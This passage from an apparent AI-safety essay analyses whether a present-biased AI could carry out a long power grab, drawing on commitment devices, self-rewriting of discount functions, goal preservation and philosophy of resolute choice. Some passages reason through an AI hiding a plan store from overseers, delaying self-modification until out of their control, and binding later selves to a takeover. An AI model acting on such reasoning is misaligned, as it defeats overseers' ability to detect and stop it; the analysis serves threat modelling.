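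Uncertainty might weaken the effect of a deadline. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each gains by cheating, a known last round also makes cooperation unravel, but a little doubt about the other player's motives can sustain it for most of the game. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that something similar could happen between the selves of one agent, but they see two difficulties. Cooperation would still break down over a long stretch before the end, which could itself be harmful. And a self would have to infer its successor's likely patience from its predecessor's, which is possible only if it doesn't already know its own β.

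## Binding the later self

A sophisticated planner can choose the best plan its later selves would follow anyway, but it can also try to change what they will do. Strotz called this precommitment, and opened his paper with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up and to add more ropes if he begs for release. A commitment device is anything an agent does now to remove or penalise choices its later self would otherwise make.

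### What commitment is worth

In the early-exit plan, which yields a reward of 30 after 20 steps, a sophisticated agent with β = 1/2 leaves early with 1 or 2, which it values at 0.5 or 1 when it sets out. If it were guaranteed to finish, it would value the plan at 15, so it would give up about 14 at the start for that guarantee. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it already expects to finish.

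Commitment is worth much less in the ten-step plan with a hard last step. The first self perceives a reward of 13.5 and, if it can be sure of finishing, a cost of 12.5, so it would pay at most 1 for commitment. The most an agent would pay can also change abruptly with its present bias. In the early-exit plan, an agent would pay about 17.6 if its β is 0.63 but nothing if its β is 0.64, because it would then finish without help.

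The device can be quite weak. In the early-exit plan, the temptation is strongest after 19 steps, when the agent compares 19 now with a perceived 15. A penalty of slightly more than 4 for leaving early would keep every self in the plan, and the agent would never incur it.

Kleinberg and colleagues study three kinds of device, which they illustrate with a growing reward like the one in the last section, where the sophisticated agent collects 1 when it could have had 613. The first is to give something up now to increase a later reward. If the agent adds 33 to the final reward, the self one step from the end values waiting at slightly more than the 323 it could take by stopping, so it waits, and so does every earlier self. The second is a bypass that leads straight to the last stage. The third is to remove an option, as a deadline does. In this example, removing the option to stop one step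 early is enough.

These remedies don't work equally well in every graph. Kleinberg and colleagues find graphs in which an agent that can only pay for larger rewards still collects an exponentially small share of the best total. With bypasses, it can always secure at least β/n of that total in a graph with n stages. Deleting a small fraction of the options also rules out exponential losses. So an AI might need to remove only a few options to hold itself to a long plan, and an overseer who removed the same options for other reasons could be helping it do so.

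A sophisticated agent may still put off binding itself. Suppose that using a binding device means giving up 5, and that the device stays available throughout the early-exit plan. A self that uses it values the result at 15 − 5 = 10, so any self that has gathered less than 10 would rather use it than leave. But each self would prefer the next one to take the loss, so the agent uses the device only after nine or ten steps, when a further delay would mean leaving.

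### Slow exits and broken contracts

Strotz distinguishes commitments that an agent can't undo from those that only penalise it for changing course. His examples include savings clubs that pay poor interest and his own choice to be paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He also noticed that people commit more readily when the sacrifice starts later. The United States Army used to offer volunteers a furlough starting the day they enlisted, which attracted men who wanted the security of army life, but not yet.

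In his 1997 paper, Laibson compares assets that are hard to sell, such as houses and pensions, to the goose that laid golden eggs. They bring large benefits over time, but an owner who tries to cash them in immediately loses much of their value. By his count, over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were of this kind.

In Laibson's model, the owner of an asset must decide to sell it one period before receiving the money. This delay is a commitment device because the owner can't sell the asset to pay for something immediately. If the agent in the early-exit plan had to wait one step to receive what it had gathered, then after 19 steps it would value leaving at 9.5 and staying at 15, so it would stay. Every earlier self would stay too. A rule that made an AI wait before spending its resources would give people time to notice what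 it was doing, but it could also remove the temptation to exit early, which would have ended the plan. Laibson similarly concludes that financial innovations that make assets easier to sell may leave people worse off by removing their means of commitment.

Laibson leaves out contracts that force a person to save, for two reasons. The person's later self would want to renegotiate, and if everyone expects renegotiation near the end, the contract unravels back to the beginning. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a penalty that exceeds the other party's loss. A court would be even less likely to hold an AI to its plan for a power grab.

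A bare promise would not bind today's language models very firmly either. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested agents built on such models and found that they broke contracts when it was convenient, even though keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. It concludes that institutions will need to provide real incentives for compliance. These contracts were with other parties, but an agent that breaks them when convenient would presumably do the same with a promise made by its earlier self.

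### What people do when they can commit

In the best-known field experiment on commitment, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered clients of a bank in the Philippines an account that restricted withdrawals until they reached a savings goal they chose. Of these clients, 28 per cent opened one. After a year, the group offered the account had increased its savings at the bank by about 80 per cent relative to a control group. The account evidently helped people save, and those who opened one may have foreseen their own weakness.

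*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that conclusion. The researchers offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between 80 dollars with no conditions and 80 dollars only if they made a target number of visits in the next four weeks. A consistent person has no reason to choose the second option, yet 64 per cent chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16. The 12-visit contract also increased attendance by about 3.5 visits among members randomly assigned to it.

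But Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that paid only if people went to the gym fewer times than the target, and 27 to 34 per cent accepted those. In a later version of the work, they report that about half of the people who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often. The two contracts can hardly both remedy the same weakness of will, so some people must have misjudged what the contracts were worth to them. Choosing a contract had little to do with how present-biased people were, or believed they were. When the researchers made people more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell.

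Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the contracts to exercise more lost the equivalent of 8 to 19 dollars each, on average. Many missed the target and forfeited the money, while others put off going and then made too many visits at the end. The estimated average β was 0.55, but people expected it to be 0.84.

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, asks why people outside experiments so rarely pay to restrict their own choices. He argues that flexibility is often worth more. An agent with a β of 0.7 might face a task whose cost varies daily between 0 and 40 dollars, while each day's delay costs 5 dollars. If it binds itself to do the task tomorrow, it will pay 20 dollars on average. If it leaves its later selves free, they will wait for a cheaper day, and the expected total is about 16 dollars, including the delay. It therefore prefers not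 to commit, even when commitment is free. In his examples, charging only 5 dollars removes most of the remaining demand for commitment, and partial naivete reduces it further.

Strotz also thought uncertainty kept precommitment from being more common. Uncertainty matters a good deal in a power grab, because an AI that had bound itself to act on a certain day could neither wait for a better day nor stop if its overseers became suspicious. A commitment device that allowed for every such case would be hard to specify in advance.

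An agent that underestimates its bias can also choose a commitment device that is too weak. *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in which low-income savers chose a savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. On average the account greatly increased savings, but 55 per cent of the savers defaulted and lost money, perhaps because they had chosen penalties that were too low.

The same mistake could make an AI more dangerous than if it had no device. Suppose an agent with a β of 0.5 believes its β is 0.53, and considers the ten-step plan with a last step of 15 and a reward of 27. Without a device, it never begins, because it expects to value the reward at about 14.3 at the last step and quit. With a penalty of 1 for quitting, it expects to finish, so it starts. But at the last step it values the reward at only 13.5. Finishing would leave it 1.5 worse off and quitting 1 worse off,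 so it quits, after completing nine steps of a power grab that it would not have begun without the device.

So commitment is a poor test of whether an AI foresees its own reversals. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) offers a sharper one. An agent that believes itself consistent will never choose to make its own possible rewards strictly worse, but a sophisticated agent sometimes will. In the paper's example, β is 1/8 and the agent has three periods in which to take a reward. The reward on offer each period is 1.5 with probability 3/4 and 0.25 with probability 1/4. The agent takes even the low reward immediately, because it values next period's average of 1.19 at only 0.15. With a tax of 0.12 on any reward, the low one is worth 0.13, slightly less than the perceived value of waiting, so the agent holds out for the high one until the last period. Its average reward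 after tax rises to 1.36. An AI that asked for such a tax would probably have foreseen its own impatience, though the gym members show that it might have miscalculated instead.

### Rewriting the discount function

An AI might also be able to change the preferences themselves, an option people lack. Strotz thought upbringing sometimes does this slowly. He supposed that most people are born with inconsistent discount functions and learn to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. He thought this training changes some people's tastes, while others only learn to act consistently and still binge occasionally.

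Miller and Yampolskiy propose that an AI could do it in one step. Their agent gives an outcome t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). It rewrites this as

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since the change. As an outcome comes one period closer, t falls by 1 and m rises by 1, so the weight stays the same. An outcome due T days after the change has a weight of 1/(1 + T) on every day until it arrives. The agent described earlier that always counted delay from Monday, and so waited for the 30, discounts in this way.

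Because the weight of each date never changes, the agent meets the condition for consistency that Lattimore and Hutter proved. They point out that an agent with any discount function can do this by attaching its current weights to calendar dates and keeping them. Every consistent way of discounting has this form, apart from a constant factor. For a present-biased agent with δ at 1, every later date has the same weight, β, on the day of the change, so from the next day onward the agent doesn't discount at all.

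Miller and Yampolskiy's agent becomes patient more gradually. After m days, it gives the next day a weight of (1 + m)/(2 + m) relative to the present one, which is 1/2 at first and 0.99 after 99 days. At each moment it discounts hyperbolically with k = 1/(1 + m), so its discount curve gets flatter every day.

| Days since the change | Relative weight of the next day | Relative weight of an outcome 50 days ahead |
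|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.95 |

Suppose the agent can give up 10 to receive 300 fifty days later. On the day of the change, it values the 300 at about 5.9 and declines. Nine days later, offered the same trade, it values the 300 at 50 and accepts. The first-day self would have approved of this later choice, so it isn't a reversal. That self counts giving up 10 on day 9 as a loss of 1 and receiving 300 on day 59 as a gain of 5. The original agent would have declined on both days. Anyone who tested the repaired agent on the first day would find it very impatient, and could badly underestimate its later willingness to begin a long plan.

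The change also keeps one peculiarity of hyperbolic discounting. Lattimore and Hutter note that hyperbolic weights don't add up to a finite total, unlike those of the other common discount functions. An agent with no fixed lifetime would therefore put an infinite value on any permanent gain, however small, and accept any finite sacrifice to get it. But the sum grows very slowly. With weights of 1/(1 + T), a gain of 1 a day needs about 92 years to make up for an immediate loss of 10. Still, lasting control is a permanent gain, and an AI that expected to last for millennia might value it highly.

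Ordinary commitment leaves a later self that wants to escape. Odysseus strains at the ropes, and Strotz observes that people who bind themselves should expect to regret it for a while. An agent rewritten so that its later self wants to carry on with the plan needs no penalties and never looks for a way out.

### Reasons not to make the change

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI might still leave its preferences unchanged, at least for a time. The simplest is that it can't change them, perhaps because its creators prevented it from doing so. This is probably the most important reason for AI agents based on language models. Their discounting comes from training, so even a model with access to its own parameters would have no single discount rate to edit. It would have to retrain itself or get someone else to retrain it.

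An AI might also be unwilling to remove its inconsistency, either because it intrinsically dislikes changing its goals or because the inconsistency is tied to something it values. Miller and Yampolskiy compare such an AI to a person who most wants to marry someone very charitable but also minds coming second to strangers. That person could stop being displeased only by no longer minding neglect from someone they love, and might prefer to stay as they are. The comparison seems less convincing for discounting, since an agent can keep the relative weights of two dates constant without changing what it wants on either date.

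A third reason is that the AI could bind its later self in other ways. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might make that self less capable or less well informed, so that it would defer to its more able predecessor. They admit that a weakened self could make bad decisions, and that the method fails if the earlier self can't anticipate what will happen. Both problems would be severe in a power grab, where the AI would have to outwit people trying to stop it.

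Two more reasons for an AI not to modify itself would only delay the change. An AI that was secretly planning to turn against people might wait until it was out of their control, to avoid revealing that it could modify itself. But then it would have to carry out the power grab with its inconsistent preferences, and the repair would come too late to help. The change itself also takes time. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AI racing to claim resources across an expanding universe, where every nanosecond of delay puts some of them out of reach forever. A short pause would matter little to a plan that takes months and would otherwise unravel.

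The last reason is that the repaired agent has to know how much time has passed, and under relativity elapsed time depends on speed and gravity. A later self that disliked its predecessor's weights might travel close to the speed of light, or near a black hole, to alter its count of m. A copy that returned from a fast journey could have different preferences from the original. None of this matters to an AI in a data centre on Earth, which could use the calendar to measure elapsed time.

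None of the six reasons prevents developers from making the change themselves. They may even make it unintentionally, if they score whole projects from the first step, as in the gym example. The AI would then not need foresight or access to its own code.

### Would an agent protect its goals?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to preserve their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes. An agent that lets its goals change will usually do less to achieve the goals it has now. This seems to give an agent a reason not to rewrite its discount function, but whether it does depends on what the agent is trying to preserve.

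An inconsistent agent must change its formula to keep its present ranking of outcomes. In the two-day example, leaving the formula alone reverses Monday's ranking. Omohundro's argument therefore supports the rewrite if the agent cares about particular outcomes on particular dates. It opposes the rewrite only if the agent values the formula itself, and so wants each later self to favour whatever is close at that time.

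Miller and Yampolskiy reach the same conclusion with a different argument. Omohundro accepted that an agent might change its goals to influence others, for instance by acquiring a dislike of giving in to blackmail so that nobody would try to blackmail it. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an inconsistent agent's later selves are in some sense other agents to it, and that it can improve their behaviour by changing the preferences they will inherit. They add that an agent can't find its later self's different choices acceptable, because the weights it gives to future dates are part of what it wants.

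If the rewrite uses no resources and has no side effects, it can never make things worse by the agent's present weights, because the rewritten agent will follow the plan those weights rank highest. The most value a sophisticated agent would give up for the change is the difference between that plan's value and the value of the plan it would otherwise follow. This difference is about 14 in the early-exit plan and nothing when the agent's preferences would never have reversed. A naive agent sees no difference, so it has no reason to rewrite anything. Once an agent has made the change, Omohundro's argument applies without complication, and the agent will want to keep its new, consistent weights.

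### Is the wish to commit a motive for seeking control?

An AI that wants to bind its later self may need resources, access to its own preferences, or freedom from people who could undo the arrangement. Time-inconsistency therefore seems to give the AI an extra reason to attempt a power grab, rather than preventing one.

The inference applies only to sophisticated agents, and even they often don't need power to commit themselves. People usually bind themselves by giving control to someone else, such as a bank or an employer. An AI that feared it would abandon a long research project could ask its overseers to hold it to the work, and they would probably agree. It would need its own means of commitment mainly for plans its overseers opposed. An AI with such a plan would already have a reason to evade their control, and the wish to commit would help it act on that reason but wouldn't give it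 a new one.

More control can also make an inconsistent agent worse off, even as judged by its present weights, because it can tempt the agent's later selves. In the early-exit plan, an agent with a β of 0.64 stays to the end because it values the 30 at 19.2, just above the 19 it could get by leaving at the last exit. If extra power made that exit worth 20, the last self would leave. Earlier selves would foresee this and leave sooner, so the agent would end up with 2. At the start, it would value its prospects at about 1.3 instead of 19.2. A sophisticated AI might therefore turn down power that a consistent one would accept.

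If control over its own preferences is hard to get, an AI would have to complete one demanding plan while still time-inconsistent in order to gain the means of completing another. If the hardest step came last, it might refuse to start because it would expect to give up at that step. The motive to bind its later self could be strong where the means of commitment were easy and quick to obtain, or where the AI cared about a legitimate long-term goal and its overseers kept changing its instructions. In the second case, the overseers could weaken the motive by agreeing to reasonable commitments themselves.

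## Keeping to a plan without being bound

An agent might also keep to a plan because of how it reasons when tempted to abandon the plan, without a commitment device or any change to its discount function. Philosophers discuss this under dynamic choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that each seem to serve someone's concerns well but together serve them badly.

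Two earlier plans, both with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, make good test cases. In the ten-step plan, nine steps cost 1 each, the last costs 15, and the reward is 27. At the last step, the agent therefore compares a cost of 15 with a perceived reward of 13.5. In the early-exit plan, the agent compares 19 now with a perceived 15 after 19 steps.

### Each choice as a precedent

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that people resist temptation by following personal rules. Someone with a personal rule treats today's choice as a precedent. If they give in today, they expect to give in on similar occasions later, so they compare two series of rewards instead of two single rewards. Ainslie thought that hyperbolic discounting could explain willpower this way, without a separate faculty of will.

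Suppose an agent weights a reward D days away by 1/(1 + D), and can have 6 now or 10 tomorrow. The 10 is worth 5, so it takes the 6. Now suppose it will face the same choice four times, three days apart, and decides all four together. The smaller rewards would arrive after 0, 3, 6 and 9 days, and are worth

6 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/7 + 1/10) = 8.96.

The larger ones would arrive after 1, 4, 7 and 10 days, and are worth

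10 × (1/2 + 1/5 + 1/8 + 1/11) = 9.16.

The agent therefore decides to wait every time. It loses 1 by waiting today, but expects to gain 0.50, 0.39 and 0.31 by waiting on the three later occasions, or 1.20 in total. With only three choices, the later gains would total 0.89, and it would take the 6. Grouping choices doesn't change what an exponential discounter chooses. If that agent prefers the 6 today, it also prefers the 6 on every later occasion, so there are no later gains to offset today's loss.

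The rule's weak point is the agent's belief that today's choice settles the later ones. The agent would most like to take the 6 today and wait on the other three occasions, which is worth 10.16. It has a reason to wait today only if taking the 6 would make it more likely to give in later. In this example, giving in today would have to lower its chance of keeping the rule afterwards by at least 83 percentage points. With ten choices, a drop of 44 points would be enough. Hyperbolic weights fall so slowly that, in a long enough series, even a slight effect on later choices would give the agent enough reason to wait today.

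The rule fails if the series has a known end. At the last choice, the agent has no later choices to protect by keeping the rule, so it takes the 6. If it foresees this, the rule unravels as the early-exit plan did. Even in an endless series, keeping the rule is only one of several equilibria, because an agent that expects to break its rule tomorrow has no reason to keep it today.

### One plan, one payoff

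Neither test case contains a series of rewards. In the early-exit plan, the agent decides many times whether to stay, but all these decisions lead to the same reward of 30, which it can count only once. After 19 steps, leaving is still worth more than staying, no matter which other decisions the agent groups with this one.

A rule would help a little near the start. The sophisticated agent leaves with 1 or 2 because it expects to leave soon anyway. If staying now were a reliable sign that it would stay to the end, it would compare 2 with 15 and stay. But the agent would break the rule after 16 steps, when the exit is worth more than the rest of the plan, and an agent that foresaw this would again leave early. The ten-step plan has only one difficult decision, so there are no others to group it with.

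The agent could adopt a broader rule, such as always finishing what it starts. Suppose it expects to meet more ten-step plans like this one, and to complete them only if it completes this one. Each later plan brings a net gain of 3, which counts as 1.5 today. Taking the hard last step now loses 1.5, so one later plan leaves the agent indifferent and two are enough for it to finish. In the early-exit plan, one later plan is enough, because the agent gives up 4 by staying but the later plan then yields 30 instead of 1 or 2, an improvement worth at least 14 today.

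Such a rule seems to give little support to a plan that the agent expects to attempt only once. The agent can decide that the rule is meant for ordinary plans and does not cover this one, and still be confident that it will finish the ordinary ones. If success would also change the agent's circumstances so much that it never needed the rule again, it would have little to lose by breaking the rule.

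### Resolute choice

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute planning. A resolute planner adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and later carries it out because that was the plan, unless something unexpected has happened. It differs from a naive planner, and also from a sophisticated one, which adjusts its plan to fit the choices it predicts it will make.

The main argument for being resolute is that it gives the agent a better outcome. The resolute agent completes the early-exit plan and gets 30, without using any resources on a commitment device. McClennen saw the problem as coordination between an agent's earlier and later selves, and on that view the two test cases differ.

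In the early-exit plan, every self does better if they are all resolute. Even the self that has to pass up the 19 gets something it values at 15. A sophisticated agent would have left with 1 or 2 long before, and this self would have had nothing. In the ten-step plan, the first nine selves gain by their own weights, but the tenth loses 1.5, and it would have lost nothing if the plan had never begun. Mutual benefit therefore gives the tenth self no reason to finish.

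The appeal isn't conclusive in the early-exit plan either. After 19 steps the earlier selves have done their part, and the present self would do even better by taking the 19. McClennen has to hold that it shouldn't, because the 19 is available only thanks to a plan that included passing it up. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the natural worry that if what matters is how the agent ranked things when it made its resolution, it seems to have little left to decide when the time comes and resembles a machine locked into its plan.

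*McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter critical of the theory, argues that the theory also assumes simpler abilities. To carry out an earlier commitment, an agent needs memory and a consistent way of evaluating things. An inconsistent discounter may remember its plan perfectly, but the way it evaluates its options changes over time.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which it is hard to see how anyone could be resolute. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, you will be paid tomorrow morning, hours before it is time to drink, and you are then free to change your mind.

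The intention is hard to form because you know that by the afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking can't affect this. So you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't now intend to drink. The contract forbids binding yourself with outside incentives, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink. It also rules out hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts.

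Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, and not a command people can give themselves. People can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. In the toxin case, there are overwhelming reasons to form the intention but none to drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide though not universal agreement that ordinary rational agents couldn't form the intention just by deciding to.

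McClennen is among those who think a rational agent can get the money. The best plan is to intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. If it is rational to adopt that plan, a resolute agent will treat it as rational to carry it out. The philosopher David Gauthier gave a related answer. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both for how they connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it. Their answer also has the awkward implication that you should make yourself ill for a day even though the money is already yours.

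Discounting plays no part in the puzzle, so an agent that discounts consistently would face the same difficulty. The ten-step plan is easier in one respect, because its reward comes after the last step and depends on completing it. At that point the agent still has a reason to continue, though its current discounting gives it a stronger reason to quit.

Kavka's view of intention matters more at the start of the plan. If intentions rest on reasons for acting, then an agent that foresees it will have more reason to quit than to finish can't sincerely intend to finish, even though that intention would be useful for getting it through the first nine steps. So when the sophisticated planner doesn't begin, it may be more because it can't intend to finish than because it chooses not to start.

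### Intentions that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives earlier plans some authority, but less than McClennen does. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he starts from the premise that people have limited resources for thinking and a great need to coordinate what they do. Someone who reopened every decision would waste effort, and neither they nor anyone else could rely on what they would do. People therefore benefit from habits of leaving settled questions alone. Bratman judges these habits by how well they serve the agent's ends in general, so refusing to reconsider in a particular case can be reasonable because it comes from a good habit.

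An agent with a habit like this could get past the hard last step, since it would never compare the 15 with the 13.5. However, the argument from limited resources is weaker for an agent that can recalculate with little effort. It would still need to coordinate, but it could check at every step whether coordination was worthwhile.

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) discusses the harder case of someone who does reconsider. You like wine with dinner but want to work afterwards, so you have a policy of drinking only one glass. When you are offered a second, you briefly prefer drinking it, just this once, to refusing it. Bratman thinks there is a presumption in favour of the policy, but a clear present preference is normally enough to overturn it. He calls insisting on the policy regardless "policy worship".

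Bratman has two arguments that temptation is different. One is that a policy has a better claim to represent where a person stands than a preference for a second glass this evening. The policy organises the person's thought and action over time, and Bratman holds that such connections help to make someone one persisting agent. The preference doesn't do this. A single long plan isn't a general policy, but it too organises what the agent does over a long period, so the argument may carry over. Present bias makes this difficult, because although each temptation is brief, the discount function that produces them all is a more permanent feature of the agent than any plan.

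The other argument appeals to regret. You know that you would later regret drinking the second glass and be glad to have refused it. Bratman thinks this undermines your present ranking, so the ranking no longer overturns the policy. In the MIT notes, the condition is that when the plan ends, you will be glad if you stuck to your resolution and will regret it if you didn't.

Both test cases meet this condition. Once the ten-step plan is over, the last step no longer has the extra weight it had when it was immediate, and the agent sees that it gave up 15 and received 27. In the early-exit plan, it would see afterward that it got 19 when it could have had 30. For an agent whose only discounting is present bias, the test gives the same answer a consistent agent would have given at the time. The test would also let the agent quit if the last step turned out to require giving up 28.

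Drinking the toxin fails the test, which makes Bratman's position easier to accept than McClennen's. Someone who drank it would have the same million as someone who didn't, plus a day's illness, and would regret keeping to the plan.

Why the agent should care about its later regret is still an open question. Bratman answers that planning agents normally identify with how they will see things later, but a discount function doesn't guarantee this. The agent at the tenth step has already counted the later reward at half weight, and it could regard the coming regret as the opinion of a later self that weights rewards differently.

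### Resolutions under pressure

The philosopher Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, defines weakness of will as being too ready to abandon one's resolutions. People usually think of it as acting against one's own judgement of what is best, but Holton points out that people who give in have often changed their judgement by then, so they do what they now think best. The inconsistent discounter that quits at the tenth step has also changed its judgement, but on Holton's definition it may still be weak-willed if it had resolved to finish.

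Holton describes a resolution as an intention to do something, combined with a second intention not to let later inclinations defeat the first. It works by keeping the agent from reconsidering what would be best. The agent would reach a new judgement if it reconsidered, but as long as it doesn't, it can keep to the plan without acting against what it believes.

*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) extends the objection to accounts that pair the intention with a desire to keep it. Even if the agent has separate reasons for that desire, temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that the separate reasons won't be enough.

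Suppose an agent that discounts inconsistently values keeping its resolution for some later benefit, such as being able to trust itself in future. It halves that benefit, as it does everything that isn't immediate, so the benefit would have to be worth at least 3 when it came to make up for the 1.5 the agent loses by taking the last step.

Bales and Handfield (2021) describe a general conflict in which an action can appear rational given an agent's beliefs and desires but irrational given its resolution. Because temptation often shifts both desire and judgement, they think this conflict threatens the authority of resolutions in general, though they believe it has a simple solution. Holton's agent avoids the conflict only as long as it doesn't reconsider its resolution. That may be difficult in the early-exit plan, where the agent meets a new and slightly better exit at every step.

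### Why should an old plan count at all?

All these accounts assume that an agent's earlier decisions can bear on what it should do now. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) sets out a family of theories on which only the agent's present aims matter. In the simplest version of this present-aim theory, people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. A second version looks to the desires they would have if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Both versions seem to imply that the agent should quit at the hard last step, because its preference for quitting doesn't depend on any mistake.

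However, Parfit counts intentions and projects as desires. If finishing had become a project that the agent cared about for its own sake, it might have enough reason to go on. But he leaves out desires for mere means, so an agent that wanted to finish only for the reward would have nothing to add to the 13.5.

Parfit prefers a third version, the critical one, which allows that some desires are irrational in themselves. This version would tell the agent to finish if present bias were irrational. In *Rationality and Time*, from the same year, he considers how hard it is to show that the bias is irrational. He imagines a man, Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is nearer, knows all the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't wish to be different. Someone with this bias might decide, five years before starting work, to spend the first half of his career in a tedious job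 that should take him to the top in the second half. When the time comes to start, he changes his mind.

The obvious criticism of Proximus is that a pain is no less painful because it comes later. Parfit calls this by far the best objection, but he argues that people who think it rational to care only about their own interests can't use it, because they disregard other people's pain even though it is just as painful.

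They also can't easily say that timing never matters. Parfit asks us to imagine waking up in hospital, unsure whether we had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most of us would hope for the ten hours yesterday and wouldn't think this irrational. If it is reasonable to care less about a pain because it is past, they need some argument for why it is unreasonable to care less about one because it is far in the future.

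These points are aimed at the self-interest theory. They show that we can't dismiss the agent who quits as obviously confused, but they don't prove that present bias is rational.

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further, arguing in *Time-Slice Rationality* that the attitudes you should have at a given moment don't depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. Your past and future attitudes can matter as evidence, but only in the way another person's can.

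Hedden's main argument uses puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans someone in New York, destroys the body and creates two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. To work out what either copy should believe, we need to know what evidence it has, but not whether it is the same person as the original. So the demands of rationality shouldn't depend on personal identity.

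That paper deals only with belief, but Hedden takes the approach further in a book, *Reasons without Persons*. A review of the book describes a student, Capricious Carrie, who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist, for no particular reason, and never completes a degree. She is irrational on the ordinary view, but if rationality concerns only one moment at a time, each of her choices may be beyond criticism. On this view, the agent at the tenth step should treat its own plan as it would treat a stranger's. The plan might be evidence about the size of the reward, but the agent already knows the size.

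Hedden's critics reply that some norms of rationality must extend over time. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, argues that the norms of reasoning do, because reasoning takes time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a norm requiring people to fill in the details of their partial plans. Both points are plausible, but neither requires an agent to finish what it planned. An agent could reason properly throughout, fill in every detail of the ten-step plan and still quit at the last step.

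DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* uses Hedden's view to question whether a rational agent's choices need to fit together over time. Its target is updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, whatever it has learned since. DiGiovanni adds that time-slice rationality is a standard of success, which an agent can meet without believing in it. An agent's first self might therefore have good reason, given its own aims at the time, to turn itself into a resolute agent, but its last self would have no obligation to go along.

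### At the last step and the last exit

The views lead to different predictions about an agent that reasons as they recommend and has reached the decisive moment.

| View | Hard last step: 15 against a perceived 13.5 | Tempting exit: 19 against a perceived 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ainslie's personal rules | Finishes if at least two similar later plans depend on it | Stays if at least one does |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Finishes, though the last self loses by it | Stays, and every self gains |
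| Bratman's stable intentions | Finishes if it doesn't reconsider, or gives weight to later regret | Stays on the same condition |
| Holton's resolutions | Finishes if it keeps the question closed | Stays if it keeps the question closed at every exit |
| Present-aim theory, first two versions | Quits, unless finishing is an aim in itself | Leaves, with the same exception |
| Hedden's time-slice rationality | Quits | Leaves |

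An agent that foresees how it will reason later takes this into account when deciding whether to begin a plan. If it knows it is resolute, it begins the ten-step plan and completes it. If it knows that at each step only its aims at the time will count, it behaves like the sophisticated planner in both plans. If it wrongly believes it is resolute, it behaves like the naive planner, and until it gives up, its behaviour looks the same as that of an agent that will complete the plan.

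Most of these philosophers ask what it would be rational to do, which doesn't settle what a particular agent will do. Naive and sophisticated planners both give no weight to their earlier decisions, so at the decisive moment they act as the last row of the table predicts. To act otherwise, an agent needs a record of what it decided and some tendency to follow that record even when a fresh calculation favors something else. It could have this tendency without any view about whether following the record is rational.

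## When later steps fall to later instances

The agent that begins a long plan may not be running when it is time to finish it. A language model's run ends when its context is full or its session closes, and a new instance has to continue from whatever the old one left behind. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes this problem in programming teams. A developer returns in the morning to an agent that no longer has the previous day's conversation, and a helper agent has no record of a decision that another agent made an hour earlier. The paper proposes a shared store of decisions and the reasons for them, which each agent reads at the start of its session and updates at the end.

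A power grab that lasted for months would need a store like this, hidden from the AI's overseers, and later instances that still wanted to carry out the plan they found there.

### Identical instances can disagree

Instances of one model can disagree about a plan even though they have the same parameters, because each counts delay from its own present. Suppose that Monday's instance, which discounts by 1/(1 + D), leaves a note advising Tuesday's instance to turn down the 16 and wait for the 30. Tuesday's instance applies the same formula, values the 30 at only 15, and takes the 16. Had it run on Monday, it would have written the same note. The two instances disagree just as one agent's successive selves do.

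If both instances counted delay from Monday, Tuesday's instance would wait, even if it had never seen the note. Instances that put the same relative value on the same dated outcomes therefore agree, even if they have no memory of one another or loyalty to one another. This is again Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency. Their proof doesn't require a single continuing agent to hold all the discount weights, so it also covers a chain of instances, even one that includes different models.

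Handovers can create reversals that a single long run would avoid. Suppose each instance counts delay from the start of its own run. An instance that runs from Monday to Wednesday keeps Monday's weights and waits for the 30. If a new instance takes over on Tuesday, it restarts the count and takes the 16. Frequent restarts would give an AI that discounted like this more chances to drop a plan.

### When each instance cares about its own stretch

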